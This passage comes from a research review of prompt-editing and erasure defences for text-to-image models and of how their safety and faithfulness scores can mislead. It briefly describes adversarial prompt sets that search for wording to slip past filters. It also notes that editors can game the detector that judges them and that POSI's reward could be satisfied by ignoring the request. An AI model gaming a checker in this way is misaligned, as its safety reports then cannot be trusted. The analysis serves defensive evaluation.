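The threshold also misclassifies some samples. On FLUX.1-dev, it missed 6.8% of unsafe samples and never activated for a benign one. On Wan2.2, where DGSR had its largest safety gains, it caught every unsafe sample but also activated for 12.6% of benign ones.

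The need for training pairs is probably a more lasting limit. Someone has to think of a harmful relation and write a safe counterpart before DGSR can learn from it. Euphemisms are difficult because none of the words names the harm, and their meanings can change. Visual likeness is difficult because ordinary objects can look like something harmful when they appear together in a picture. A system might generalise from similar training examples in both cases, but Gong and colleagues didn't test them separately.

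Attention maps may not reveal such meanings either. When Zhang and colleagues inspected FLUX.1's attention maps for their harmful pairs, they found the individual objects but no separate sign of the harmful relation. DGSR could still succeed because its network receives more than the maps, but the network has to learn the social meaning of a combination from its training data.

Yang and colleagues' safety method also changes attention in FLUX.1. They recommend the method mainly for harms that depend little on context. For medical, artistic or journalistic pictures, they advise adding context-aware moderation or human oversight.

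### Finding relations in the text

A system can also look for harmful relations before generation starts. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) does this for hateful stereotypes, which often combine the name of a group with an object or activity that is harmless by itself. The system contains 31 patterns, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It changes "a Muslim near explosives" to "a Muslim person walking through an airport", but leaves "a Muslim architect" unchanged.

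Adding the patterns to a list of slurs and coded terms raised the F1 score for detecting implicit hate from 0.41 to 0.79. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues then compared repairs on 430 prompts that matched a pattern. Replacing only the subject left 76% of the harmful structures in place, replacing only the object left 41%, and replacing the whole relation left 8%. The subject-only result makes sense if the new subject is a neutral name for the same group, because the stereotype remains.

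The system's own pattern matcher produced these percentages, so they favour replacements the matcher was designed to accept. Replacing the whole relation also adds more invented detail to the scene, such as the airport. The method also depends on its stored terms and patterns. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues removed half of them, the full text system's F1 score for implicit hate fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

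### Independent tests

DGSR's published results come from its designers, but Zhang and colleagues independently tested CoGFD, an older relation-level method. CoGFD changes a generator's weights to erase a combination of concepts while trying to preserve each concept on its own. On ten of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, SDXL avoided the harmful combination 22.8% of the time without protection and 37.6% of the time with CoGFD.

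Much of that gain came from drawing the two objects together less often. When both did appear, CoGFD avoided the harm in only 11.8% of cases, compared with 6.2% for unmodified SDXL. SPEED, an eraser that doesn't model combinations, matched CoGFD's overall avoidance rate of 37.6%, and KSCU reached 44.6%. CoGFD was better at preserving the separate objects. It drew them successfully 95.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for SPEED, 91.3% for KSCU and 95.9% for the unmodified model.

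Gong and colleagues also found that DGSR was stronger on FLUX.1-dev than both CoGFD and *GrOCE* (2025), which uses a graph of related meanings to decide what to suppress. Neither comparison shows how DGSR would handle pairs like the syringe and the powder. Zhang and colleagues have released their prompts, so anyone with a working copy of DGSR could test this.

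## How are safety and faithfulness measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers who test a prompt editor usually report separate scores for safety and faithfulness, often measured on different prompts. A method can therefore score well on both without producing a single picture that is both safe and close to what the user wanted.

### Counting harmful pictures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get past a defence, but Qi and colleagues measure it in two ways. They count the prompts that a filter lets through, whereas for methods that alter the generator they count unsafe pictures. They then compare the two kinds of figure directly. SafeGuider's 5.5% on the sexual prompts in I2P is the share that its recogniser missed, while the 32.4% for ESD, an erasure method, comes from running a detector on the generated pictures. SafeGuider's figure therefore leaves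 out any prompt that the recogniser caught but the editor failed to make safe.

Qi and colleagues evaluate those edited prompts with the nudity removal rate, the percentage drop in a detector's findings of nudity compared with the unprotected generator. If the findings drop from 200 to 30, the rate is 85%. The rate can also be negative. One setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion* scored −24% on a set of attack prompts because the detector found more nudity with the protection than without it. A high rate can be misleading too. If the detector counts exposed body parts and every picture goes from four to one, the rate is 75% even though every picture still contains nudity.

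Other researchers report the share of pictures that a classifier judges inappropriate. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the result depends on whether they count by picture or by prompt. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt with FLUX.1 Dev. Their detectors flagged 24.7% of the pictures, but 54.0% of the prompts produced at least one flagged picture. If every picture had the same independent chance of being flagged, about 94% of the prompts would have produced one, so the flagged pictures are concentrated in certain prompts.

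Whether a safety method appears to help can depend on which of these two rates is used. When Xue and colleagues added SAeUron, an older safety method, to the same generator, the share of flagged pictures fell to 21.0%, but the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture rose to 57.3%. The second rate probably matters more for a service that shows users four pictures at a time.

### How reliable are the detectors?

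Most of these scores come from two programs. NudeNet finds and labels exposed body parts in a picture. Q16, which also covers other kinds of harm, compares the picture's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings for safe and unsafe content and gives the picture the label of the closest match.

*SHIFT* (2026) counts a picture generated from an I2P prompt as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts. The nine include feet, armpits and the belly, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach could count as a safety failure.

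NudeNet-style detectors also miss a lot of nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector was only 75 to 78% accurate on three sets of pictures, and that it missed nudity far more often than it raised false alarms. A low score may mean very little for less visual kinds of harm, such as harmful financial advice, because it isn't obvious what a harmful picture would look like. Detectors flagged only 4.4% of the pictures that FLUX.1 Dev made from a set of harmful prompts about financial advice, and Xue and colleagues warn that such low rates may reflect blind spots in the detectors.

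In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that the detectors NudeNet and Q16 often rate meaningless noise from a collapsed generator as safe. They propose having a vision-language model (a chatbot-like model that can also read pictures) label each picture SAFE, PARTIAL, FULL or NOTRELEVANT. The last label separates collapsed or unrelated pictures from successful edits, which a yes-or-no detector can't do.

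Vision-language models have their own problems as judges. GPT-4o refused to score some unsafe pictures in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), which counted every refusal as unsafe. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-4o 16 frames from each video, so it could miss a brief harmful moment between two frames. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between the safety scores of GPT-4o and Q16 across models and settings. The two judges therefore largely agree about which settings are safer, but they could still disagree about many individual pictures.

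### Measuring what the user still gets

CLIPScore is the most common measure of faithfulness. CLIP turns the picture and the text into embeddings, and the score is based on the cosine similarity between them, usually multiplied by 100. CLIPScore detects whether the main subject is present but is much less reliable for details such as who is doing what to whom.

CLIPScores from different papers aren't comparable. On COCO captions, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.3 in Yoon and colleagues' tests, 28.4 in Qi and colleagues' and about 26.6 in *PromptSafe* (2025), probably because the researchers used different captions or versions of CLIP. Even within one paper, a small drop in CLIPScore can hide a large loss. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a filter called GuardT2I refused 48% of the COCO captions, but the average CLIPScore fell only from 28.4 to 24.7.

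TIFA is more specific. A language model writes questions about the prompt, such as "Is there a man?" and "Is he in a park?", and a second model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. For a harmful prompt, some of the questions concern the harm, and a good edit should fail those. A tester could remove them, which would make TIFA well suited to judging edits. The published tests of SAFREE use TIFA only on ordinary captions.

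FID compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID measures the distance between the two sets of lists as

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ is the average of a set, Σ is its covariance (how the features vary together) and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. FID detects blur and distortion, but it ignores the prompts completely. If someone shuffled all the pictures so that each went with the wrong prompt, the FID would stay the same.

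What FID measures also depends on the comparison set. Xie and colleagues compare their pictures with real COCO photographs, which tests realism, while Yoon and colleagues compare theirs with pictures from the unprotected generator, which tests how much the protection changed the pictures.

LPIPS compares two pictures through the features of an image-recognition network. A score of 0 means the network's features are the same for both. *SP-Guard* (2025) uses it to compare the protected picture with the one the unprotected generator would have made. The comparison works well if an edit leaves the layout alone, but a picture can keep everything the user asked for and still score badly because, for example, a man now stands on the left.

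In one test, Yoon and colleagues removed the style of one artist, Kelly McKernan, and checked whether the generator could still imitate others. SAFREE changed the pictures in the other artists' styles far more than a rival method did, with LPIPS scores of 0.39 and 0.03. But GPT-4o named the artist correctly 78% of the time for SAFREE and 81% for the rival, so most of the visual change evidently had little effect on the style.

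Researchers can also compare the edited prompt with the original without generating an image. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) does this by taking the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. This is quick, but it can't show what the generator will draw. It is also a poor guide to whether the harm has gone, since "a naked man in a park" and "a clothed man in a park" are likely to have very similar embeddings.

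### The prompts used in tests

Maljkovic and colleagues and Qi and colleagues describe most of the prompt sets that appear in this research.

| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 prompts from the website Lexica in seven categories of harm, many without explicit words |
| ViSU | Pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, with 5,000 pairs for testing |
| COCO | Captions for photographs of everyday scenes |
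| MMA-Diffusion | Sexual prompts, with disguised versions that have similar embeddings |
| SneakyPrompt | Harmful prompts in which a search replaces sensitive words until a filter accepts them |
| Ring-A-Bell | Strings that a search has matched to a harmful concept in the embedding space |
| P4D | Prompts with added tokens that an algorithm has tuned to produce banned content |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompts tuned to recover concepts that someone has erased from a generator |

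The prompt sets differ greatly in difficulty. In Yoon and colleagues' tests for nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 without protection has an attack success rate of 17.8% on I2P and 98.7% on P4D. Lowering the rate to 10% would therefore be a modest improvement for I2P but an excellent result for P4D.

Researchers also select different parts of I2P. Maljkovic and colleagues used 340 prompts. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested violence with the 150 prompts that had Q16 ratings of at least 0.95, then used Q16 again to score the results. If some prompts had high ratings partly by chance, their scores would tend to fall in a new test even without protection.

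### Faithfulness scores for prompts that didn't need editing

SafeGuider's CLIPScore on COCO captions is 28.41, the same as the unprotected generator's. Its recogniser flagged only three of the 2,000 captions (0.15%), and the other 1,997 went to the generator unchanged, so the score barely measures how SafeGuider's editing affects faithfulness. Qi and colleagues report removal rates and a few example pictures for the harmful prompts that SafeGuider edited, but no faithfulness score.

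Studies usually measure safety on harmful prompts and the quality or faithfulness of the pictures on benign ones, as Xie and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, *PromptSafe* and *SafeText* (2025) do. The benign test is still necessary, particularly for methods that change the generator's weights and could damage every picture, but it doesn't measure faithfulness on harmful prompts.

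An editor that used SafeGuider's recogniser and replaced every flagged prompt with "a bowl of fruit" would have a nudity removal rate close to 100% on the prompts it edited and an almost perfect score on COCO. By the usual measures, it would be one of the best methods available, even though no user whose prompt was flagged would get what they asked for.

COCO captions rarely contain phrases such as "nude tones" or "gunshot wounds", so they don't test an editor on the benign requests it is most likely to spoil.

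### Using the same detector to edit and to judge

HyPE both guides HyPS's edits and checks them, so an edit can leave a prompt harmful in a way HyPE doesn't detect, and the test will count the result as a success.

The problem gets worse when an editor tries many versions of a prompt. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 10% of harmful prompts, and an editor proposes 20 versions that are all still harmful. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The editor will then choose an accepted version, and the same detector will rate it safe. SafeGuider searches through many versions in this way, but Qi and colleagues avoid this circularity in their removal rates by using NudeNet and Q16 to classify the pictures.

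Some researchers have added a second judge. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* used NudeNet to guide the generator, acknowledged that also using it for evaluation was circular, and added LLaVA and GPT-4o as judges. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* had the same problem with NudeNet. A second nudity classifier gave somewhat different scores, but the proposed method still did best. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a system with NudeNet and an OpenAI moderation tool, then tested it with Q16, which was not used in training. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

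These checks make it less likely that the methods only evade one detector. They help most when the second detector makes different mistakes from the first. Q16 is built on CLIP, so it may not be fully independent of an editor that uses CLIP embeddings.

### One similarity score with two meanings

Maljkovic and colleagues compare prompts edited by HyPS with the original harmful prompts. The average similarity is 0.82 with one text encoder and 0.87 with CLIP, which they take as evidence that the edits preserve what the user wanted. They also use CLIPScore to compare the new pictures with the original harmful prompts, and take a lower similarity as evidence of safety.

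Both readings are reasonable in part, because the original prompt contains the harmless request as well as the harm. But a single score can't separate the two. Suppose the prompt is "a man gets killed in a park":

| Picture | Similarity to the prompt | If similarity means faithfulness | If similarity means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man being killed in a park | High | Best | Worst |
| A man walking in a park | Medium | Middling | Middling |
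| A bowl of fruit | Low | Worst | Best |

The picture the editor should aim for ranks second on both measures. An unchanged prompt gets the best text similarity, and a picture unrelated to the request gets the best safety score.

The same ambiguity affects image search, where Maljkovic and colleagues report two measures. Safe@k is the share of the first *k* results that are safe. Recall@k measures how often the original caption's picture appears among those results. Because that picture is harmful, they treat a fall in recall as an improvement, but recall would also fall if the edit turned the query into nonsense.

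*SP-Guard* and *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance* both use LPIPS to measure preservation on harmful prompts, and give better scores to pictures that look more like the unprotected generator's output. A system with no protection would therefore get a perfect score. Both papers also report safety, and *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* compares the safety of different methods at similar levels of preservation. Considering both scores is fairer than looking at either alone, but it still can't show whether a method changed the harmful part of the picture or the background.

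### Comparing the edit with a safe counterpart

A better reference would be a version of the request with only the harm removed. Lee and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, for an unsafe prompt, the target should be what the unchanged generator produces for a nearby safe prompt. Staying close to the generator's original output makes sense when the prompt is safe, but would preserve the harm when it is unsafe.

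Xue and colleagues wrote rules for making such pairs. Their system, SafeDIG, needs a safe counterpart for each harmful training prompt. The counterpart should remove the unsafe action, attribute or intent and keep the subject, scene, style, lighting, viewpoint and composition. For example, a violent scene becomes a non-violent one with the same layout and style.

To make a pair, they first use the prompt and its category label to identify the risky phrase. If the harm is confined to that phrase, they use a template to replace it with a harmless one. If the harm is more spread out, they cautiously rewrite the prompt, keeping as much of the context as possible. They discard the pair if the new prompt is still unsafe, introduces another kind of harm, or changes the main harmless content.

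SafeDIG uses these pairs to learn how harmful and safe prompts differ inside the generator. Xue and colleagues don't use them to score pictures, but a tester could. If the safe counterpart is "a man walks in a park", the tester could calculate the edited picture's CLIPScore against that sentence or base TIFA's questions on it. The bowl of fruit would then score badly, as it should. The tester would still need a separate safety check, because a picture of the killing also contains a man and a park.

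The quality of the pairs matters a great deal. In one ViSU example printed by Maljkovic and colleagues, the harmful prompt describes a mother beating her child in a bathroom, while its safe partner describes only a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink. An edit that removed the violence but kept the mother and child would match this partner less well than one that deleted both people. For MMA-Diffusion, Maljkovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the safe versions, then inspected all 905 pairs. One safe version replaces a sexual act between an older woman and her husband with "giving her husband a present", which keeps both people. The researchers used these pairs to test detection, but they could also have compared HyPS's edits with the safe versions.

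Even a carefully written pair of a harmful prompt and its safe counterpart allows only one answer, when several may be acceptable. The man in the park could be walking, reading or asleep, and an edit shouldn't lose points for choosing a different activity from the one in the counterpart. Translation researchers handle a similar problem by comparing a translation with several human versions. A tester could likewise write a few safe counterparts for each prompt and score the edit against the closest one.

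SafeDIG's discard rule removes prompts whose harm can't be separated from their main content, which are the hardest to edit faithfully. A test built only from the remaining pairs would make editors look better than they are, so a paper that uses such a test should report how many prompts were discarded.

### What people have rated

Human ratings could settle many of these questions, but the available ones are narrow. For *SHIFT*, two people looked at 120 pictures per concept, without knowing which came from the modified generator, and recorded only whether a particular object was present. The "human preference" score in *SafeEditor* (2025) comes from a model trained on people's earlier choices between pictures, not from people judging the edits. In the DGSR test of whether shared content survived, the judge was a vision-language model.

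None of these studies asked people who had made a mixed request whether the edited picture gave them what they wanted. A simple study could show raters the original prompt and the edited picture, then ask them to mark each harmless thing requested as present or missing and to judge any remaining harm separately. The people who wrote the prompts would be the best raters, because only they know whether the man or the park mattered more.

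## What happens when flagged words are deleted, swapped or rewritten?

Once a system has flagged a word such as "killed", it can delete the word, replace it, or rewrite the whole prompt. These edits work with any generator that accepts written prompts, and a user can read the edited prompt. But deleting "killed" from "a man gets killed" leaves "a man gets", which isn't a usable request, so the system may need to replace the word instead.

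Maljkovic and colleagues tested this choice directly. They built three versions of HyPS that use the same word scores and differ only in the edit:

- The simplest version deletes the highest-scoring words.
- Another version looks each word up in Merriam-Webster's thesaurus and swaps in an antonym. If the thesaurus has none, it deletes the word.
- The most elaborate version also starts with the thesaurus, but if there is no antonym, the language model Qwen3-14B writes a replacement.

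In the HyPS example, the thesaurus turns "naked" into "clothed". It has no antonym for "masturbating", so the language model replaces that word with "sitting". When the thesaurus offers several antonyms, HyPS picks the one whose CLIP embedding is most similar to the harmful word's. This keeps the new prompt close to the old one, but it also favours the antonym that CLIP associates most strongly with the harm.

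### Deletion satisfies the detector more often

HyPE, the detector that had flagged the prompts, accepted about 85% of them after deletion and about 65% after editing with the language model. The thesaurus-and-delete version fell in between. In the published design, HyPS edits a flagged prompt once and passes it to the generator, so a service would have to add its own check to catch edited prompts that HyPE would still flag.

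The lower figure may mean that the replacements leave some harm behind. For example, "clothed" often appears in writing about nudity, so an encoder may place it near "naked". But deletion could also have an advantage unrelated to safety. Removing a word makes a prompt less specific, and hyperbolic encoders tend to place general ideas near the centre, in the region that HyPE accepts.

Maljkovic and colleagues recommend the language-model version when meaning matters. Its average similarity is 0.82 measured with the sentence encoder SBERT and 0.87 with CLIP. The researchers don't report the same figures for deletion, so it's unclear how much more meaning the language-model version preserves than deletion does.

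### A search test with almost no difference

They also tested the edits on image search. They took 3,702 unsafe captions from UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe pictures, and used CLIP to find the best-matching pictures before and after each edit.

| Search text | Safe pictures in first place | Caption's own picture in first place | Safe pictures in top five | Caption's own picture in top five |
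|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| Delete | 49.3% | 6.9% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Antonym or delete | 49.0% | 7.0% | 44.1% | 20.9% |
| Antonym or language model | 49.3% | 7.1% | 44.2% | 21.1% |

The three edits give almost identical results. The largest gap in first-place safety is 0.34 percentage points, or about 13 captions out of 3,702, which could easily be chance.

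One likely reason is that the edits change the same words, and the two thesaurus versions make the same swap whenever an antonym exists. Search also depends less on grammar than image generation does. CLIP condenses the whole caption into one embedding, so once the harmful word is gone, "a man in a park" and "a man sitting in a park" probably find similar pictures. A generator has to draw the man doing something, so the replacement word matters more.

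The test may also be too coarse to detect a difference. If about half of the pictures in the collection were safe, a search that ignored the caption would score about 50% for safety. Searches with the edited captions still returned the original picture in the top five about 21% of the time, so the captions kept some of their meaning. But the test doesn't measure whether the safe results showed the people, objects and places in the caption.

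The zeros in the top row are also odd, because they mean that none of the 18,510 pictures in the top-five results for the original captions was safe. That would be surprising if the search included safe pictures, many of which presumably show similar scenes. If the unedited search used only the unsafe pictures, the rise from 0% to 49% would overstate the effect of editing.

### Does an antonym keep the user's intent?

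Maljkovic and colleagues instruct Qwen3-14B to preserve the prompt's "semantics, meaning, and intent" and to change harmful words to their "safe opposites". These goals are compatible if the harmful word was incidental. Someone who wanted a portrait of a dancer, and gave little thought to the word "naked", may be happy with a clothed dancer. For someone who wanted a nude, the rewritten prompt reverses the main request.

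Any safe edit will disappoint the second user, but replacing a word with its antonym can also change the image more than safety requires. Deleting "naked" from "a naked woman on a beach" leaves "a woman on a beach", and the generator can draw her in a swimsuit. "A clothed woman on a beach" may put her in a coat. Deletion works well here because adjectives are usually optional, but deleting a verb can leave a fragment such as "a man gets". An editor could therefore reasonably delete adjectives and replace verbs.

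Replacing a harmful word with an explicit antonym is more useful than deleting it when the rest of the prompt also suggests the harm. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the name of the burlesque performer Dita Von Teese can produce unsafe pictures even without any explicit word. If a prompt asked for her "nude", deleting that word might change little, while replacing it with "clothed" would at least push the picture away from nudity.

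Replacing a violent word with its opposite can still produce a violent image. If "a man gets killed" became "a man gets revived", the picture might still show a body on the ground. Choosing opposites from a thesaurus also leaves out context, so "a dress in nude tones" could become "a dress in clothed tones".

The language model can avoid some of these mistakes because it reads the whole sentence. One example in its instructions replaces "head" in "a bird eating a head" with something like "fruit" or "bread". Neither word is an opposite of "head", but both keep the bird and the eating. But the instructions also forbid any mention of injury, death, drugs or crime, so a prompt that mixed nudity with a harmless first-aid lesson could lose the lesson too.

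### SafeGuider's search over deletions

SafeGuider only deletes words, and it chooses which ones by searching through combinations. It removes tokens from the prompt and encodes the rest, so this is a text edit, although Qi and colleagues describe the output as a new embedding.

The search starts from the leave-one-out ranking. It then builds up sets of deletions over as many as 25 rounds and keeps the six most promising versions of the prompt after each round, a method known as beam search. An acceptable version must pass two tests:

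- Its safety score must reach 0.8. This is stricter than the 0.5 that decides whether SafeGuider edits a prompt at all.
- The cosine similarity between its end-marker embedding and that of the original prompt must be at least 0.5.

Leave-one-out can miss duplicates such as "nude" and "naked", because removing one leaves the other in the prompt. Searching through combinations helps because a version with both words removed should pass. The search also needs far fewer checks than trying every combination. A 20-token prompt would need at most 120 checks per round, even if the search tried every remaining token for each of its six versions.

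The similarity test is a weak guarantee of faithfulness. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the new embedding can be quite far from the old one. SafeGuider also can't repair a sentence that has lost its verb, because it never adds words.

In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeGuider removed 82 to 93% of detected nudity, depending on the prompt set, and 93 to 96% of other harmful content. It had the highest removal rate in all nine comparisons, beating the best rival by one to six percentage points. On the sexual prompts in I2P, it removed 83.3%, compared with 81.0% for the checker that replaces unsafe pictures with black squares, so its main advantage over the checker is that the user gets a picture.

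With SafeGuider, about a sixth of the nudity on I2P remained. The recogniser had missed only 5.5% of these prompts, so most of the remaining nudity probably came from prompts that SafeGuider had edited. Evidently, a prompt can get a high safety score and still produce an unsafe picture.

There is no faithfulness score for the harmful prompts that SafeGuider edited. The nearest evidence is an ablation test in which Qi and colleagues switched off the recogniser's first check and ran the search on every prompt, including ordinary COCO captions. The captions' average CLIPScore fell from 28.41 to 28.29.

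That drop of 0.12 is small but hard to interpret. Many captions presumably scored above 0.8 already, so the search may have deleted few words or none. The scores also seem to vary for other reasons. In another version of the ablation, the system kept the first check and replaced flagged pictures with black ones. This affected only three of the 2,000 captions, but the average fell by 0.06. GuardT2I's results on the same captions imply that a refusal lowers a caption's score by about 8 points, so three refusals should have lowered the average by only about 0.01. Much of the 0.06 must have come from something else, perhaps random differences between pictures, and the same could be true of the 0.12.

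The ablation also clarifies how much time SafeGuider adds. The first check took about 0.04 seconds, while running the search on every prompt added about 23 seconds. The 12 seconds that Qi and colleagues report for the complete system is therefore probably an average over unflagged prompts, which need almost no extra time, and flagged ones, which need about 23 seconds.

### Training a model to rewrite prompts

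Some prompts contain no obvious word to delete. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a request for a famous actress in the style of *Bathing the Red Horse*, Petrov-Vodkin's 1912 painting of naked riders. Their system, POSI, kept the actress and the painting but added "a serene moment". It also dropped "oil painting" and "concept art", which had nothing to do with the nudity.

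POSI was an early attempt to train a model specifically for this job. Wu and colleagues wrote a few pairs of toxic and clean prompts by hand, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce clean versions of several thousand I2P prompts in the same way. They trained a smaller language model on these pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model rewrote a prompt, Stable Diffusion drew the result, and the model received a reward based on the picture:

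reward = 5 − 5 × Q16(picture) + min(0.31, CLIP(new prompt, picture)) − penalty.

Q16(picture) is the Q16 detector's probability that the picture is inappropriate, and CLIP(new prompt, picture) is the similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt. The penalty grows as the model's rewrites become less like those it produced before reinforcement learning.

The formula gives far more weight to safety than to matching the text. The safety part can vary by 5 points, while the similarity part cannot exceed 0.31. Lowering Q16's probability by 0.062 raises the total as much as the maximum similarity does. Wu and colleagues capped the similarity because high values made training unstable and the pictures less safe.

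The similarity part of the reward also compares the picture with the new prompt instead of the user's original. If POSI rewrote every request as "a bowl of fruit" and the generator drew one, both parts of the reward would be high. Only the penalty discourages this, because the earlier model would rarely have written such a prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that comparing with the new prompt makes training more stable and helps preserve the harmless part of the request, since early rewrites stay close to the originals.

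On 300 I2P prompts, POSI cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 49% to 24%. On a set of templates written to provoke harmful pictures, the share fell from 72% to 26%. These figures rely partly on Q16, which was also used to train the model, but a classifier not used in training gave similar improvements, from 25% to 13% on the I2P prompts and from 74% to 26% on the templates.

POSI also helped some generators that already had protection. With the strongest setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the share for I2P fell from 18% to 11%. But with the erasure method ESD, it stayed at 24%, and the share for harassment rose from 22% to 31%. Rewriting can evidently interfere with another defence, perhaps by describing the scene in words that ESD doesn't suppress.

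### Giving a general-purpose model instructions

Zhao and colleagues' VALOR system needs no training. It checks the prompt against a list of banned words and compares the prompt's embedding with those of unsafe phrases. It also looks for inappropriate combinations of place and activity, such as pole dancing in a parliament, and for prohibitions, because a generator given "naked running is forbidden" may draw a naked runner.

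If a check finds a problem, VALOR has a language model rewrite the prompt using instructions for that type of problem. It uses the rewritten prompt only if that prompt passes another safety check. VALOR then checks the picture, and if the picture is unsafe, it adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and generates another picture.

These steps can change much of what the user asked for. The instructions for ordinary harmful content ban words such as "blood" and "zombie" and recommend "fantasy metaphors" in their place. A user who wanted a realistic photograph could get a metaphorical illustration instead. Style is part of the request when a user wants a photograph, although Zhao and colleagues describe the added style phrase as leaving the user's intent unchanged.

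With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from the website 4chan, and from 67.9% to 92.7% on the sexual prompts in I2P. The 4chan result was the best in the comparison, but the erasure method RECE did slightly better on I2P, at 92.9%.

VALOR's CLIPScore on I2P was 27.69, compared with 26.70 without protection and 21.05 for RECE. It's strange that removing the harm would make pictures match harmful prompts better. The score may compare each picture with the rewritten prompt rather than the original, which would explain the result. In that case, a high score shows that the generator followed the rewrite, which may have discarded most of what the user wanted.

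Zhao and colleagues also tried rewriting every prompt without checking it first. They report a false-positive rate of 100%, because a system that rewrites everything treats every harmless prompt as harmful. The pictures changed much less than that rate suggests. On a set of prompts about social norms, 97.3% of the pictures were safe and the CLIPScore was 25.84, compared with 96.8% and 26.17 for the full system. These averages could still hide serious damage to some harmless requests.

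VALOR added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt, depending on the language model and the generator. That delay is minor for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which took about 35 seconds per picture on the test hardware, but the slowest language model more than doubled the 1.8 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed. A very small language model can save money, but with a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, VALOR missed about a third of the prompts with misleading prohibitions, compared with at most 8% for the three larger models.

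Stricter instructions might keep more of the request. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as a stand-in for POSI and instructs it to return harmless prompts "unchanged, character-for-character". When rewriting harmful prompts, the model must not add details or shorten the text for brevity. These rules would have stopped POSI from dropping "oil painting", but a model can't follow them exactly when removing the harmful words leaves a gap in the sentence.

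Instructions to preserve a prompt's content during rewriting can also preserve its harmful content. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting is much less effective on text that the user wants drawn in the picture than on direct requests.

### Looking at the picture before rewriting

POSI uses images only during training. When a user submits a prompt, it rewrites the text without checking what the generator would produce. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* by Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) points out that a prompt that looks safe can still produce a harmful image, and that a rewriter can needlessly change a prompt that would have produced a safe one.

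The method generates a picture from the original prompt and passes both to a vision-language model. The model either accepts the picture or writes a new prompt, which the generator uses to make another picture. This continues until the model accepts a picture or reaches a limit, set at three rewrites in the tests. To keep training simple, the model receives only the original prompt and the latest picture, so it can't learn from a sequence of failed attempts.

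Jeon and colleagues first trained the model on GPT-4.1's decisions about 3,390 I2P prompts and their pictures. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for safety and for similarity between the picture and the user's original prompt. Comparing the picture with the original prompt makes it harder than in POSI to earn a high reward by ignoring the request, although that prompt still includes the harm. The model also gets a bonus for accepting a picture, so it should rewrite only when the expected improvement is substantial.

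They tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where 49% of the pictures made from unedited prompts were inappropriate. BLIP is a similarity score like CLIPScore, but it is computed with a different model.

| Method | Inappropriate pictures | BLIP score | Prompts for which the model accepted a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | – |
| 3B model, one rewrite | 18% | 0.233 | 8% |
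| 3B model, up to two | 15% | 0.219 | 12% |
| 3B model, up to three | 13% | 0.212 | 15% |
| 7B model, one rewrite | 19% | 0.245 | 37% |
| 7B model, up to two | 17% | 0.240 | 78% |
| 7B model, up to three | 16% | 0.239 | 89% |

More rewrites made the pictures safer but less similar to the request. Some of that loss is desirable, so it is fairer to compare systems with similar safety. The larger model with up to three rewrites left 16% of pictures inappropriate and had a BLIP score of 0.239, while the smaller model with up to two left 15% inappropriate and had a score of 0.219. The larger model therefore seems to have kept more of the harmless content.

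The acceptance rates may explain this. The detectors accepted about half of the original pictures, but the smaller model accepted only 8%. It must have rewritten many prompts that needed no change, which is one of the problems the method was meant to solve. The training data may have contributed to this, since Jeon and colleagues had told GPT-4.1 to act as an "extremely conservative" safety model with "zero tolerance". The larger model accepted 37% at the first look, much closer to the detectors' share.

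Accepting more pictures also reduces computing, because every rewrite requires a new picture. With a limit of three rewrites, these rates imply an average of about 3.7 pictures per prompt for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. Jeon and colleagues say this extra computing is the method's main limitation. The method also starts by generating whatever the original prompt asks for, so a service that used it would create some harmful pictures, even if no user saw them.

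## What happens when the embedding is edited instead of the words?

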